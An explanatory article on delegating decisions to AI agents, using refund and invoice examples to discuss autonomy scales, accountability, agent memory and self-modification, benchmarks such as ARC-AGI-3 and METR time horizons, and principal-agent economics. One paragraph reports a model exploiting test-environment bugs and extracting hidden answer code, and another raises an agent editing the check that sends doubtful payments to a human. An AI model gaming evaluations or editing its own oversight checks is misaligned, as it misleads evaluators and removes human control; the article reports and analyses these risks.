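# Delegating decisions to autonomous AI agents: how adaptability widens what machines decide, and who answers for it

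## What is handed over when a decision is delegated

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world, such as searching a database, sending an email or moving money. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can interpret instructions in ordinary language. Companies and public bodies have left decisions to software for decades, but until recently somebody had to write down in advance, or estimate from past records, how the software should treat each kind of case. An agent can also handle cases that its instructions don't cover. This adaptability widens the set of decisions that people can sensibly delegate, but it also makes it harder to say afterwards who answers for them.

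Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent handle refunds. A customer writes that her lamp arrived cracked and that she missed the 30-day return window because she was in hospital. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, interprets the refund policy, and pays, refuses or offers something in between. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the kinds of work that were hard to automate before, because it involves judgement, exceptions and context. A conventional program could have applied the 30-day rule, but it could have made an exception for the hospital stay only if a programmer had anticipated that situation.

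Four properties of this agent are easy to confuse. Its *capability* is what it can do; if the payment tool works for any sum, the agent is capable of refunding $5,000. Its *authority* is what it may decide or do. The retailer might let it refund up to $200 by itself and require an employee's approval above that. Its *discretion* is the range of choices it has within that authority. If the policy allows refunds "where the circumstances reasonably justify it", the agent may choose to refund the full price, refund half, send a new lamp or refuse. Its *autonomy* is how far it acts in practice without a human taking part.

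Each of these can change independently of the others. A better model raises capability but doesn't change the $200 limit. If the retailer replaces "reasonably justify" with a list of twelve accepted reasons, discretion shrinks but the limit stays the same. If the employee who approves the large refunds gets 300 requests a day and clicks yes to all of them, the agent's autonomy has grown even though nobody changed a setting.

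*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between authority and autonomy for agents that manage supply chains. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which developers *design* an agent to operate without user involvement. The two definitions give different answers for the employee who clicks yes 300 times a day, and the first, practical one is more useful for working out who really made a decision.

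### Delegation is more than dividing up work

Delegation gives another party the authority to make a decision. The person or organisation that delegates, called the *principal*, remains answerable for having done so. In the refund example, the retailer is the principal. A programmer who breaks the refund process into "find the order", "check the date" and "send the money" has divided a task but not delegated a decision, because nobody has gained any authority.

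*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task. Authority, responsibility and accountability pass with the task, and the parties also need clear roles and boundaries, clarity about the delegator's intent, and a way to establish trust. The definition covers humans and AI systems on either side, but excludes very simple outsourcing, such as a program calling a subroutine.

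The definition describes delegation done well, but many real handovers to software have had no clear roles or boundaries. The transfer of accountability also can't mean that the delegator no longer has any. A shop manager who lets a clerk sign refunds still answers for the choice of clerk, the refund limit and the supervision. The clerk also becomes accountable, to the manager. It is much less clear whether an AI agent can become accountable at all.

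Delegating is therefore a decision too, and people can overlook it. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Braun (2019) complains that public debate takes the delegation of human decisions to machines for granted and goes straight to improving the algorithm. He would rather begin with when, why and how to delegate. He also borrows a contrast from political science between a "delegate", who has no discretion, and a "trustee", who has full discretion. The refund agent falls somewhere between the two, and its position depends largely on the word "reasonably" in the policy.

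### Which decisions are harder to hand over

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, including complexity, duration and cost. Four of these matter most for what follows.

Criticality is the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it goes badly. One wrong answer about a $30 lamp is a nuisance, but an agent that handles ten thousand complaints a month will repeat a misreading of the policy in every similar case. A retailer that rated criticality one refund at a time would miss the combined effect of those errors.

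Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to check the result. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, so the delegator hardly needs to trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research is at the other extreme, and Tomašev and colleagues think it needs either a highly trusted delegatee or expensive human oversight. With a refund, the retailer's ledger shows in seconds whether $30 reached the right card, but checking whether the lamp was really cracked on arrival may take a photograph, a call to the courier and some guesswork.

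Checking the facts cannot settle whether a hospital stay *ought* to excuse a late return. That question involves subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than fact. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where a human typically has to specify what is wanted and give feedback over several rounds. A retailer that has never decided how generous to be with refunds has the same problem, and may not notice until the agent has been granting or refusing them on its behalf for some months.

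Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects of a decision. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, executing a financial trade or deleting a database is not, and Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on authority and liability for such irreversible steps. A refund is partly reversible, since the retailer can ask for the money back but would lose some goodwill. The retailer can more easily reverse a wrongful refusal, by paying the refund, but only if somebody finds out that the refusal was wrongful, so reversibility is worth little where verifiability is low.

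### How software came to choose its own steps

The early form of this kind of delegation was the expert system, a program that encoded specialist knowledge so that people could leave routine decisions to it. Public agencies similarly automated decisions on tax assessments, social security payments and traffic fines, on a far larger scale. A system that makes or largely settles decisions about people or resources is called an *automated decision system*.

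Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how this changed the agencies. Street-level officials, who dealt with individual clients, had once exercised ample discretion. In some fields they had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. Discretion moved to these analysts and designers, who exercised it once, for everybody, when they turned the law into code, before any particular case came in. Zouridis et al. later asked whether newer technology had opened another phase, with new questions about checks, balances and accountability.

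In many later systems, a statistical or machine-learning model estimates the decisive rule from past cases, instead of a person writing it. The model gives each new case a score, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a benefit claim is fraudulent. US courts have used risk scores in decisions on pre-trial detention and sentencing. People still choose which records the model learns from, which outcome it predicts and what score counts as high. An official or a further rule then turns the score into a decision.

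An agent chooses and carries out steps rather than just returning a number. OpenAI describes an LLM that manages the workflow, picks tools according to the current state of the task, and runs in a loop until it reaches an exit condition such as a final answer or an error. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* adds that agents "adapt mid-task based on information they encounter". The refund agent might ask the customer for a photograph, see a courier's label on the broken box and open a claim against the courier, although nobody specified that sequence in advance. (Some agents also carry changes over from one task to the next, through memory or retraining.) Individual cases are thus decided with discretion again, but the agent now exercises it instead of a street-level official.

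The word "agent" is older than this ability. Trumpler and colleagues point out that supply-chain researchers worked with software agents for decades, but most of these relied on handcrafted rules and predefined protocols and struggled with unforeseen situations. Agents have also not replaced older kinds of software. OpenAI advises companies to confirm that a task needs an agent, since a deterministic program, one that always treats the same input the same way, may be enough.

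### Measuring how much the machine does

Engineers graded the division of work between people and machines long before LLMs existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for controlling undersea equipment remotely. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out) and giving each function its own level. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

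On this scheme, the refund agent's level varies by task and refund size. It gathers and analyses information unsupervised, so it ranks near the top for both. It decides on refunds up to $200 at level 7, assuming that the retailer gets a report afterwards, and on larger ones at level 5. Once a decision is final, payment is automatic. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, and critics object to any single scale on which more automation necessarily means less human control.

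Feng and colleagues built their scale for AI agents, and they grade the role left to the user. Applied to refunds, with an employee in the user's place, it comes out like this:

| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee handles the complaint and asks the agent for a summary or the relevant clause of the policy |
| 2 | Collaborator | Employee and agent share out the work, and the employee can take over at any point |
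| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks the employee along the way how to read the policy |
| 4 | Approver | The agent decides alone, and turns to the employee only when it is stuck or the sum is large |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the employee can read the log and switch the agent off |

The retailer's agent is at level 4. OpenAI advises a similar arrangement, in which humans oversee large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, describes most AI agents as not fully autonomous, which suggests that level 5 remains unusual.

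The scale does not measure how much money an agent can commit. If the retailer raises the limit from $200 to $5,000, the agent has twenty-five times the spending authority per refund but stays at level 4. The scale's user roles also make sense here only if someone acting for the principal fills them. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and for a refund that is arguably the customer, who has no power to approve anything.

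Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and environment, would work at all five levels. The distinction seems right as far as it goes, since a very capable agent that must ask before every step has little autonomy. Trumpler and colleagues offer a little evidence, though only from one simulated game, the beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was weakly linked to costs, and more of it helped the companies upstream and harmed those downstream.

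The distinction between autonomy and capability is less clear when autonomy is measured. To find an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues propose running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement round by round until it succeeds often enough. But a better model would get a higher level even if its developers had changed nothing about when it consults people, so the test partly measures capability.

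### Answering for the decision

None of these scales determines who is accountable when the agent gets a refund wrong. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The consequences can include a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation.

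Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. Some scholars would leave them out. He also doesn't accept transparency as a substitute for accountability, since no particular forum has to scrutinize published information. A complete log of the refund agent's actions is useful to an ombudsman, but it doesn't amount to accountability until somebody has the standing to question the retailer about it.

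If a conventional program refuses the customer with the cracked lamp, the retailer can point to the 30-day rule, an ombudsman can judge whether the rule is fair, and a court may order the retailer to pay. If an agent refuses her, there may be no rule behind the refusal, only the agent's own account of its reasons, which may not be accurate. The ombudsman then has no fixed standard to judge the refusal by, and the agent might decide the same case differently on a second run if it has changed in the meantime. The retailer can argue that it neither chose nor foresaw the outcome, and the agent has no money or career to lose.

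All of this comes from adaptability, the property that made the agent worth having. Adaptability makes delegation more valuable because the principal no longer has to foresee every case, but a principal who has not foreseen a case is badly placed to explain it, to show that it was decided properly, or to accept the blame for it. Delegation to an agent may weaken accountability in this way, but it does not have to. Clerks with discretion were often poor at explaining their decisions too, and an agent can record every step it takes. A forum can also ask a retailer about the decisions it made itself, such as where it set the limit, how it worded the policy and how closely it chose to watch the agent.

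## How AI agents adapt, and how reliably

AI agents adapt in several ways, which differ in how long the change lasts and who can find it afterwards. An agent may work out an unfamiliar case and keep nothing from it. It may also write itself a note, get a newly trained model, or change its own instructions and tools. These last three are *persistent adaptation*, meaning changes to the agent that outlast the task in which they arose. Persistent adaptation is harder to answer for because the agent that decides later cases is not quite the same as the one someone approved.

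Suppose an accounts department uses an AI agent to check suppliers' invoices against purchase orders and pay them. A new supplier sends an invoice in a layout the agent has not processed before. The first page gives a total of €12,400, but the second deducts a €3,100 deposit that the company has already paid, so the correct payment is €9,300.

### Adjusting within a task

Training sets an LLM's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay fixed while the agent works. The agent adapts because its *context* changes. The context is the text the model responds to: its instructions, the invoice, the result of each tool call and its own reasoning so far. Each result affects the next step. The agent sees that €12,400 matches the purchase order, reads the second page, searches the ledger for a deposit, finds one and pays €9,300.

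The context disappears when the task ends, so next month the agent has to work out the layout again, and it may get it wrong this time. But a mistake can't spread to later invoices through the agent's memory.

The context also has a maximum size. When a long task exceeds it, the software around the model, called the *harness*, can drop the oldest messages or use *compaction*, which means summarising the history and continuing from the summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company runs ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex with compaction and with the model's earlier reasoning retained. Agents that adjust within a task are therefore in ordinary commercial use.

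### Notes and memory

Suppose the agent saves a note after paying: "Tile supplier deducts deposits on page 2; pay the net amount." The next time an invoice arrives from this supplier, the harness puts the note into the context. The model is the same as before but the decision may be different. An accountant can read the note, correct it or delete it, which is a large advantage over anything buried in the parameters. (Deleting it doesn't recover any money that the agent has already paid out because of it.)

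A bad note can look like a good one. "Pay the lower of the two totals" would also have produced €9,300 this time, but it would underpay the supplier as soon as the second page carried a subtotal instead of a balance. Nobody would have had a reason to check the note, because it came from a correct payment. Researchers have started to study failures of this kind. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026), a paper on how agents can keep learning, cites one study of agents' "experience-following behavior" and another titled *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*. An agent that follows its past too closely will repeat a stored mistake, and constantly rewriting its notes can spoil the good ones.

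Some research systems also change how the memory works. *MemEvolve* (2025) describes a framework in which the memory's architecture evolves in response to feedback from tasks. The resulting memory systems involved the agent more in managing its memory and organised their contents in hierarchies with several levels of abstraction. This makes inspection harder for an accountant. Besides reading the notes, she needs to know which ones the agent will retrieve for a given invoice, and that may have changed since last month.

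Memory between conversations is already common in consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, but memory systems that redesign themselves are still a research idea.

### Retraining and model updates

A developer can instead change the model's parameters by training it further, for example on several thousand past invoices and the accountants' corrections. The model may then handle deposits from every supplier better without needing a note. It may also behave differently on invoices that have nothing to do with deposits, and nobody can read the parameters to see how its behavior changed. The practical way to find out is to run the old and new versions on the same invoices. The company can undo the change only by returning to the old version, if the developer still offers it.

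*Continual learning* is the attempt to let a system keep learning from new experience without losing what it could do before. This is difficult because training a neural network on new material can damage older skills. For example, a model that trains heavily on tile invoices might get worse at freight invoices. Researchers described this problem in the 1980s as catastrophic interference, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) still cites their work.

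Some researchers therefore try to let agents learn without changing the model's parameters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) focuses on memory, while *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) uses the harness for what its subtitle calls "continual adaptation beyond model parameters". Leaving the parameters unchanged avoids one kind of forgetting, but an agent that learns through notes can be misled by faulty ones. The variety of approaches suggests that researchers haven't settled how an agent should keep learning on the job.

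Commercial models mostly change when the developer releases a new version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196*. A company that always took the newest model would have changed its invoice agent repeatedly in half a year without changing its payment policy.

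### Changing its own instructions, tools or code

The agent could also write a small program that reads this supplier's layout, save it as a tool, and add a line to its own instructions to use the tool on all of the supplier's invoices. A program is easier to examine than a set of parameters. A software engineer can read it, test it on old invoices and restore the previous version. But somebody has to do that work, and an agent that writes a tool for every new supplier will soon have more code than the accounts department can check.

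ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a good example of an agent building tools during a task. The foundation, which publishes tests of how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems, let GPT-6 Astra write and run code in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while playing a series of unfamiliar puzzle games. In a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for navigation, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what it observed. Astra built these tools for one game, but the adaptation would persist if a harness saved such tools and offered them to the agent in later tasks.

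Saved tools can also do harm. *Holding a Steady Course* cites *Agent skills can be harmful*, a 2026 paper on failures that come from "skills", packages of instructions or code that an agent loads when a task seems to need them. A tool written for the tile supplier might misread similar-looking invoices from another supplier. The risk is greater if the agent can also edit the check that sends doubtful payments to a human, so a company may want to approve such edits in advance.

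*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) gives the fullest treatment of how agents change themselves. It distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by which internal states an agent can modify by itself, based on its own past actions, reflections and feedback. The two kinds of agent may have the same components. The survey groups these states into the model, the context (instructions and memory), the tools, and the architecture (how the parts of the system, or several agents, fit together).

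This definition excludes ordinary model updates, because the developer makes them, not the agent. That is reasonable for research on self-improvement but leaves out too much for delegation, because the accounts department cares whether the agent will treat the next tile invoice differently, whoever caused the change. Separating notes from instructions is also useful, although the survey groups them together. The note "This supplier deducts deposits" records a fact that an accountant can check, while the instruction "pay without asking if the difference is under €5,000" changes what the agent will do.

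| Route | What goes in | What changes | How long it lasts | Who can inspect or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting within a task | The invoice, search results, the agent's reasoning so far | The context | Until the task ends | Anyone with the log, though the provider may hide the reasoning; the payment itself needs a separate reversal |
| Notes and memory | A record of how the case went | Stored text that the harness retrieves later | Until a person or the agent edits or deletes it | Whoever can open the memory store |
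| Retraining or model update | Many past cases, with corrections or scores | The parameters | Until the next version | The developer, mostly by testing; the company can go back only if the old version is still on offer |
| Changing its own instructions, tools or code | Failures, test results and feedback from earlier work | Instructions, programs, sometimes the harness | Until someone restores an earlier version | Whoever has the files and their version history |

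Self-modification is harder to identify in commercial products than memory or model updates. A coding agent could reuse a program it wrote for one task as a tool for the next, but the clearest cases of agents that systematically redesign themselves come from research.

### Measuring adaptation to the unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra played are abstract and turn-based, and they come without instructions. An agent has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the game works, and plan. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The score compares the agent's number of actions with this baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. It rewards learning from little experience, which is close to what the accounts department wants from an agent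 facing an unfamiliar invoice.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The two harnesses differ in what the model carries forward from one move to the next. On the Standard harness, the model chooses what to record in notes, which are visible. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts the history when it gets long. Changing the harness had a larger effect than raising the reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness, which used the maximum setting.

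An earlier experiment by OpenAI helps explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test rather than the model, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its finding. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster.

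A model's adaptability depends partly on the harness it runs in, so a buyer can't read it off a leaderboard. An invoice agent that loses its reasoning between the first page and the second may find the deposit but have no record of why it was looking for it. A supplier of agent software could improve or ruin such an agent by changing one memory setting, without changing the model. A company ought to test, and later approve, the model and the harness together.

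Even journalists who follow the field have confused gains from the model with gains from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

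The higher-scoring harness relies on reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. The Standard harness leaves notes that an outsider can read, and Astra's were precise, with its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. A company might therefore have to choose between an agent that adapts better and one whose adaptation it can follow, at least until providers let customers see the reasoning a model carries forward.

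ARC Prize also acknowledges that the test is limited to deterministic games with closed-ended goals. Suppliers don't behave as predictably as these games, and an agent that solves a maze in fewer moves than most people hasn't shown that it can tell an honest invoice error from fraud.

### When the environment changes by itself

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, which wait for the player's next move, the simulated environments in *Gaia2* (Froger and colleagues at Meta, 2026) change independently of what the agent does. An agent in an accounts department may face similar conditions if a supplier emails a corrected invoice while the agent is still checking the first one. Agents in *Gaia2* must also work under time limits, cope with irrelevant events, resolve ambiguous requests and collaborate with other agents. A verifier checks each action that changes something, such as sending a message, so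 the test can catch an agent that reaches the right end state after a wrong step.

*ARE* (2025), by Froger and colleagues, describes the platform behind the benchmark. The benchmark has 800 basic scenarios and another 320 that modify some of them. In some of the modified scenarios, an autonomous agent replaces an app such as email or shopping, so the agent under test must deal with another agent instead of giving a program a command. Other scenarios require the agent to act at a set time or after a particular event, without a reminder.

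The results showed trade-offs between reasoning, efficiency and robustness, which makes sense for tasks with deadlines. An agent that spends ten minutes thinking about a payment may reach a better decision, but the supplier may have withdrawn the invoice by then.

Newer tests separate the kinds of change. *DynaWeave* (2026) lists several, including CostBench, where tools fail or prices change and the agent has to replan cheaply, ToolMaze, where some failures are temporary and others permanent, and ClawArena, where new evidence should make the agent revise its beliefs. *DynaWeave* itself adds plausible events to existing static tasks, so researchers can compare an agent's performance on the same task with and without changes. That comparison is useful to anyone considering delegation. If an agent pays 95 of 100 invoices correctly when nothing happens, but only 70 when corrections arrive halfway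 through, the company knows that the agent has trouble handling changes rather than paying invoices in general.

### Why average ability is a poor guide to delegation

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, which is a broader ability than adaptation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability. At the 50% horizon, it should succeed half the time. The measure became well known partly because agents' horizons have doubled every few months.

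A 50% success rate is too low for most delegated decisions. METR's figures of May 2026 give Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of about three hours, although the technology commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the latter as four hours from METR's chart. The 80% horizon also does not always rise in step with the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data, gives GPT-5.2 a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours and the later Claude Opus 4.6 one of 12 hours. Their 80% horizons are 66 and 70 minutes, so the later model is hardly better for work that needs an 80% success rate.

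On METR's fitted curve, higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. The odds of success rise by a constant factor each time the task shrinks by a constant factor. For Opus 4.6, the odds are 1:1 (50%) on 12-hour tasks and 4:1 (80%) on 70-minute tasks, which are about a tenth as long. Shortening the tasks to a tenth again, or about 7 minutes, would raise the odds to 16:1 (94%). At that rate, a company that used the agent to pay 2,000 invoices a month would still get about 120 wrong.

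Even this may be too optimistic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming such a regular curve, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally difficult for the systems. If so, delegating 7-minute tasks instead of 30-minute ones adds little reliability.

The horizons themselves are also uncertain, for several reasons:

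- METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little left to show where it would fail.
- Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.
- The human times are estimates too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in them could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

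METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how such runs are counted, and that METR trusts neither number. Finding an unforeseen way to reach a goal is a kind of adaptability, but an accounts department that judged its agent by the number of invoices cleared would not want it to adapt by breaking the rules.

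Estimates from real work are lower than those from the benchmark. In a November 2026 update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Using similar data, Naam estimated that success drops below 80% once tasks are longer than about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His OpenAI estimate includes his own correction for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these minutes and METR's hours comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster. This can't explain the whole gap if, as Naam estimates, it is more than thirtyfold.

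OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work is more useful than any of these averages. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A manager who knew only the average would trust the agents too little with monitoring and far too much with the serving code. The invoice agent may also be excellent with familiar layouts and poor with deposits, and an overall accuracy of 97% would not show this if few suppliers take deposits. That figure also describes the agent only as it was on the day of the test, before it had saved any notes about the tile supplier.

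Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's newest evaluations, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving at work that software can check, but were weaker where success depended on judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier to apply in mathematics or coding than in work where nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. The difference matters for discretion. Software can check whether €9,300 is the right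 sum, but deciding whether to pay a struggling supplier two weeks early, because the company will need its tiles again next year, takes judgement.

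## When it pays to give an agent discretion

A company can sensibly leave a decision to an agent with imperfect judgement if every alternative is worse. Economists studied this choice long before AI agents existed, as part of the *principal-agent problem*. In this problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent, usually a person) who knows more about the case or acts unobserved, and whose goals differ somewhat from the principal's. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives insurance, employment contracts and the delegation of decisions as common examples.

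Discretion is valuable because the agent can respond to facts that the principal doesn't have. The drawback is the agent's *bias*, the consistent difference between what the agent would choose and what the principal would want in the same circumstances. Bias in this sense doesn't have to involve prejudice or selfishness. A refund agent is biased if its refunds always exceed what the retailer would give by a tenth of the price, whether because of its training or a vague policy.

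### A fixed rule, full discretion or a cap

Holmström modelled limited discretion in 1984, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes the standard version of his model, which fits the refund agent well. Suppose a refund can be any share of the price, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). The right share is the one the retailer would choose if it knew all the facts. It varies from case to case, with every value equally likely. The agent has all the facts, and its preferred refund is the right share plus a bias, *b*. The loss from a wrong refund is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1. The retailer can't pay the agent to behave differently, but it can restrict the agent's choices.

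The retailer's best fixed rule is to refund half the price every time. This refund is wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. An agent with full discretion is always wrong by exactly its bias, *b*, so the loss is *b*². With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.01, less than an eighth of the loss from the fixed rule.

The retailer can do slightly better still by capping refunds at 1 − *b*, which is 0.9 here. In the four-fifths of cases where the right share is below 0.8, the agent still overpays by 0.1. In the other fifth, it always pays 0.9, so its error ranges from 0.1 too much to 0.1 too little. The average loss in those cases is a third of *b*², or 0.0033. The overall loss is 0.8 × 0.0100 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087. A lower cap would prevent more overpayment but underpay the most deserving customers by more, and these two effects balance at 1 − *b*.

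So a customer whose lamp arrived in pieces never gets a full refund. The retailer accepts this because it can't tell her case from those where the agent is too generous.

The general formula for the loss under the best cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, for biases up to 0.5. The cap matters more as the bias grows:

| Bias | Fixed rule | Full discretion | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 (cap at 0.90) |
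| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 (cap at 0.80) |
| 0.35 | 0.0833 | 0.1225 | 0.0653 (cap at 0.65) |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 (cap at 0.50) |

When the bias is above about 0.29, full discretion is worse than the fixed rule, but discretion with a cap is still better than the rule until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the agent always wants to pay at least half, so it always pays the capped amount, just as it would under the fixed rule. A company that distrusts its agent can therefore often do better by lowering the cap than by taking the decision away.

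The result doesn't depend much on every right answer being equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied a principal with a series of biased subordinates. They found that when the biases are small, a similar arrangement, called threshold delegation, is best under almost all common distributions of the right answer. The principal accepts proposals up to a certain size and decides the larger ones herself. Many firms handle their division managers' investment plans this way, and the retailer's $200 limit works similarly.

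### Asking the agent for advice instead

The retailer could also have the agent report on each case and leave the decision to an employee. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation with this kind of reporting. He found that the principal does better by delegating to the better-informed party unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

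If the agent only advises, an employee who knows that it favours generous refunds will adjust its recommendations downward, and an agent that expects this will exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel worked out in 1982 that the agent can then credibly say only which broad range the right answer lies in, a result that Alonso and Matouschek describe. With a bias of 0.1, the agent can at best convey whether the right share is below or above 0.3. The employee then refunds the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65, and the average loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from letting the agent decide.

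Dessein's argument may not carry over to AI agents, because it assumes an adviser that slants its reports to get its way. An LLM might describe the broken lamp accurately and still set too generous a refund. Advice also works better when the employee can check it. Economists call information *hard* if the recipient can verify it, like a photograph of the lamp, and *soft* if she can't, like the agent's impression that the customer is honest. Dessein's argument is strongest for soft information. But the case for delegating depends on the agent's bias being modest, and a retailer will struggle to find out how biased its agent is when decisions rest on soft information.

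Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Alonso and Matouschek point out that employees who expect to be overruled may act strategically, which keeps the firm from making full use of what they know. This objection is weaker for an AI agent that doesn't anticipate vetoes. The main drawback of a veto is then the time it takes from the person who holds it.

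### What adaptability adds

The agent in Holmström's model always knows the right answer, but real agents don't, and they differ a lot in how well they cope with unfamiliar cases. A small extension to the model can allow for this, though it is an illustration, not a result from the delegation literature.

Let *V* be the variance of the right action across cases, and *r* the share of this variance that the agent tracks. An agent with *r* = 0 treats every case alike, and one with *r* = 1 tracks every difference in the right action. The best fixed rule ignores these differences, so its loss is *V*. The agent's loss is (1 − *r*)*V* from the differences it misses, plus *b*² from its bias *b*. Delegation therefore beats the fixed rule when *b*² is smaller than *rV*.

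Suppose the retailer has three classes of complaint. Late deliveries are much alike, damaged goods vary more, and disputes over custom-made furniture vary most. The agent's bias is 0.2, so delegation pays wherever *rV* is above 0.04:

| Class of complaint | *V* | *rV* at *r* = 0.3 | *rV* at *r* = 0.6 | *rV* at *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Damaged goods | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
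| Custom-made furniture | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.180 |

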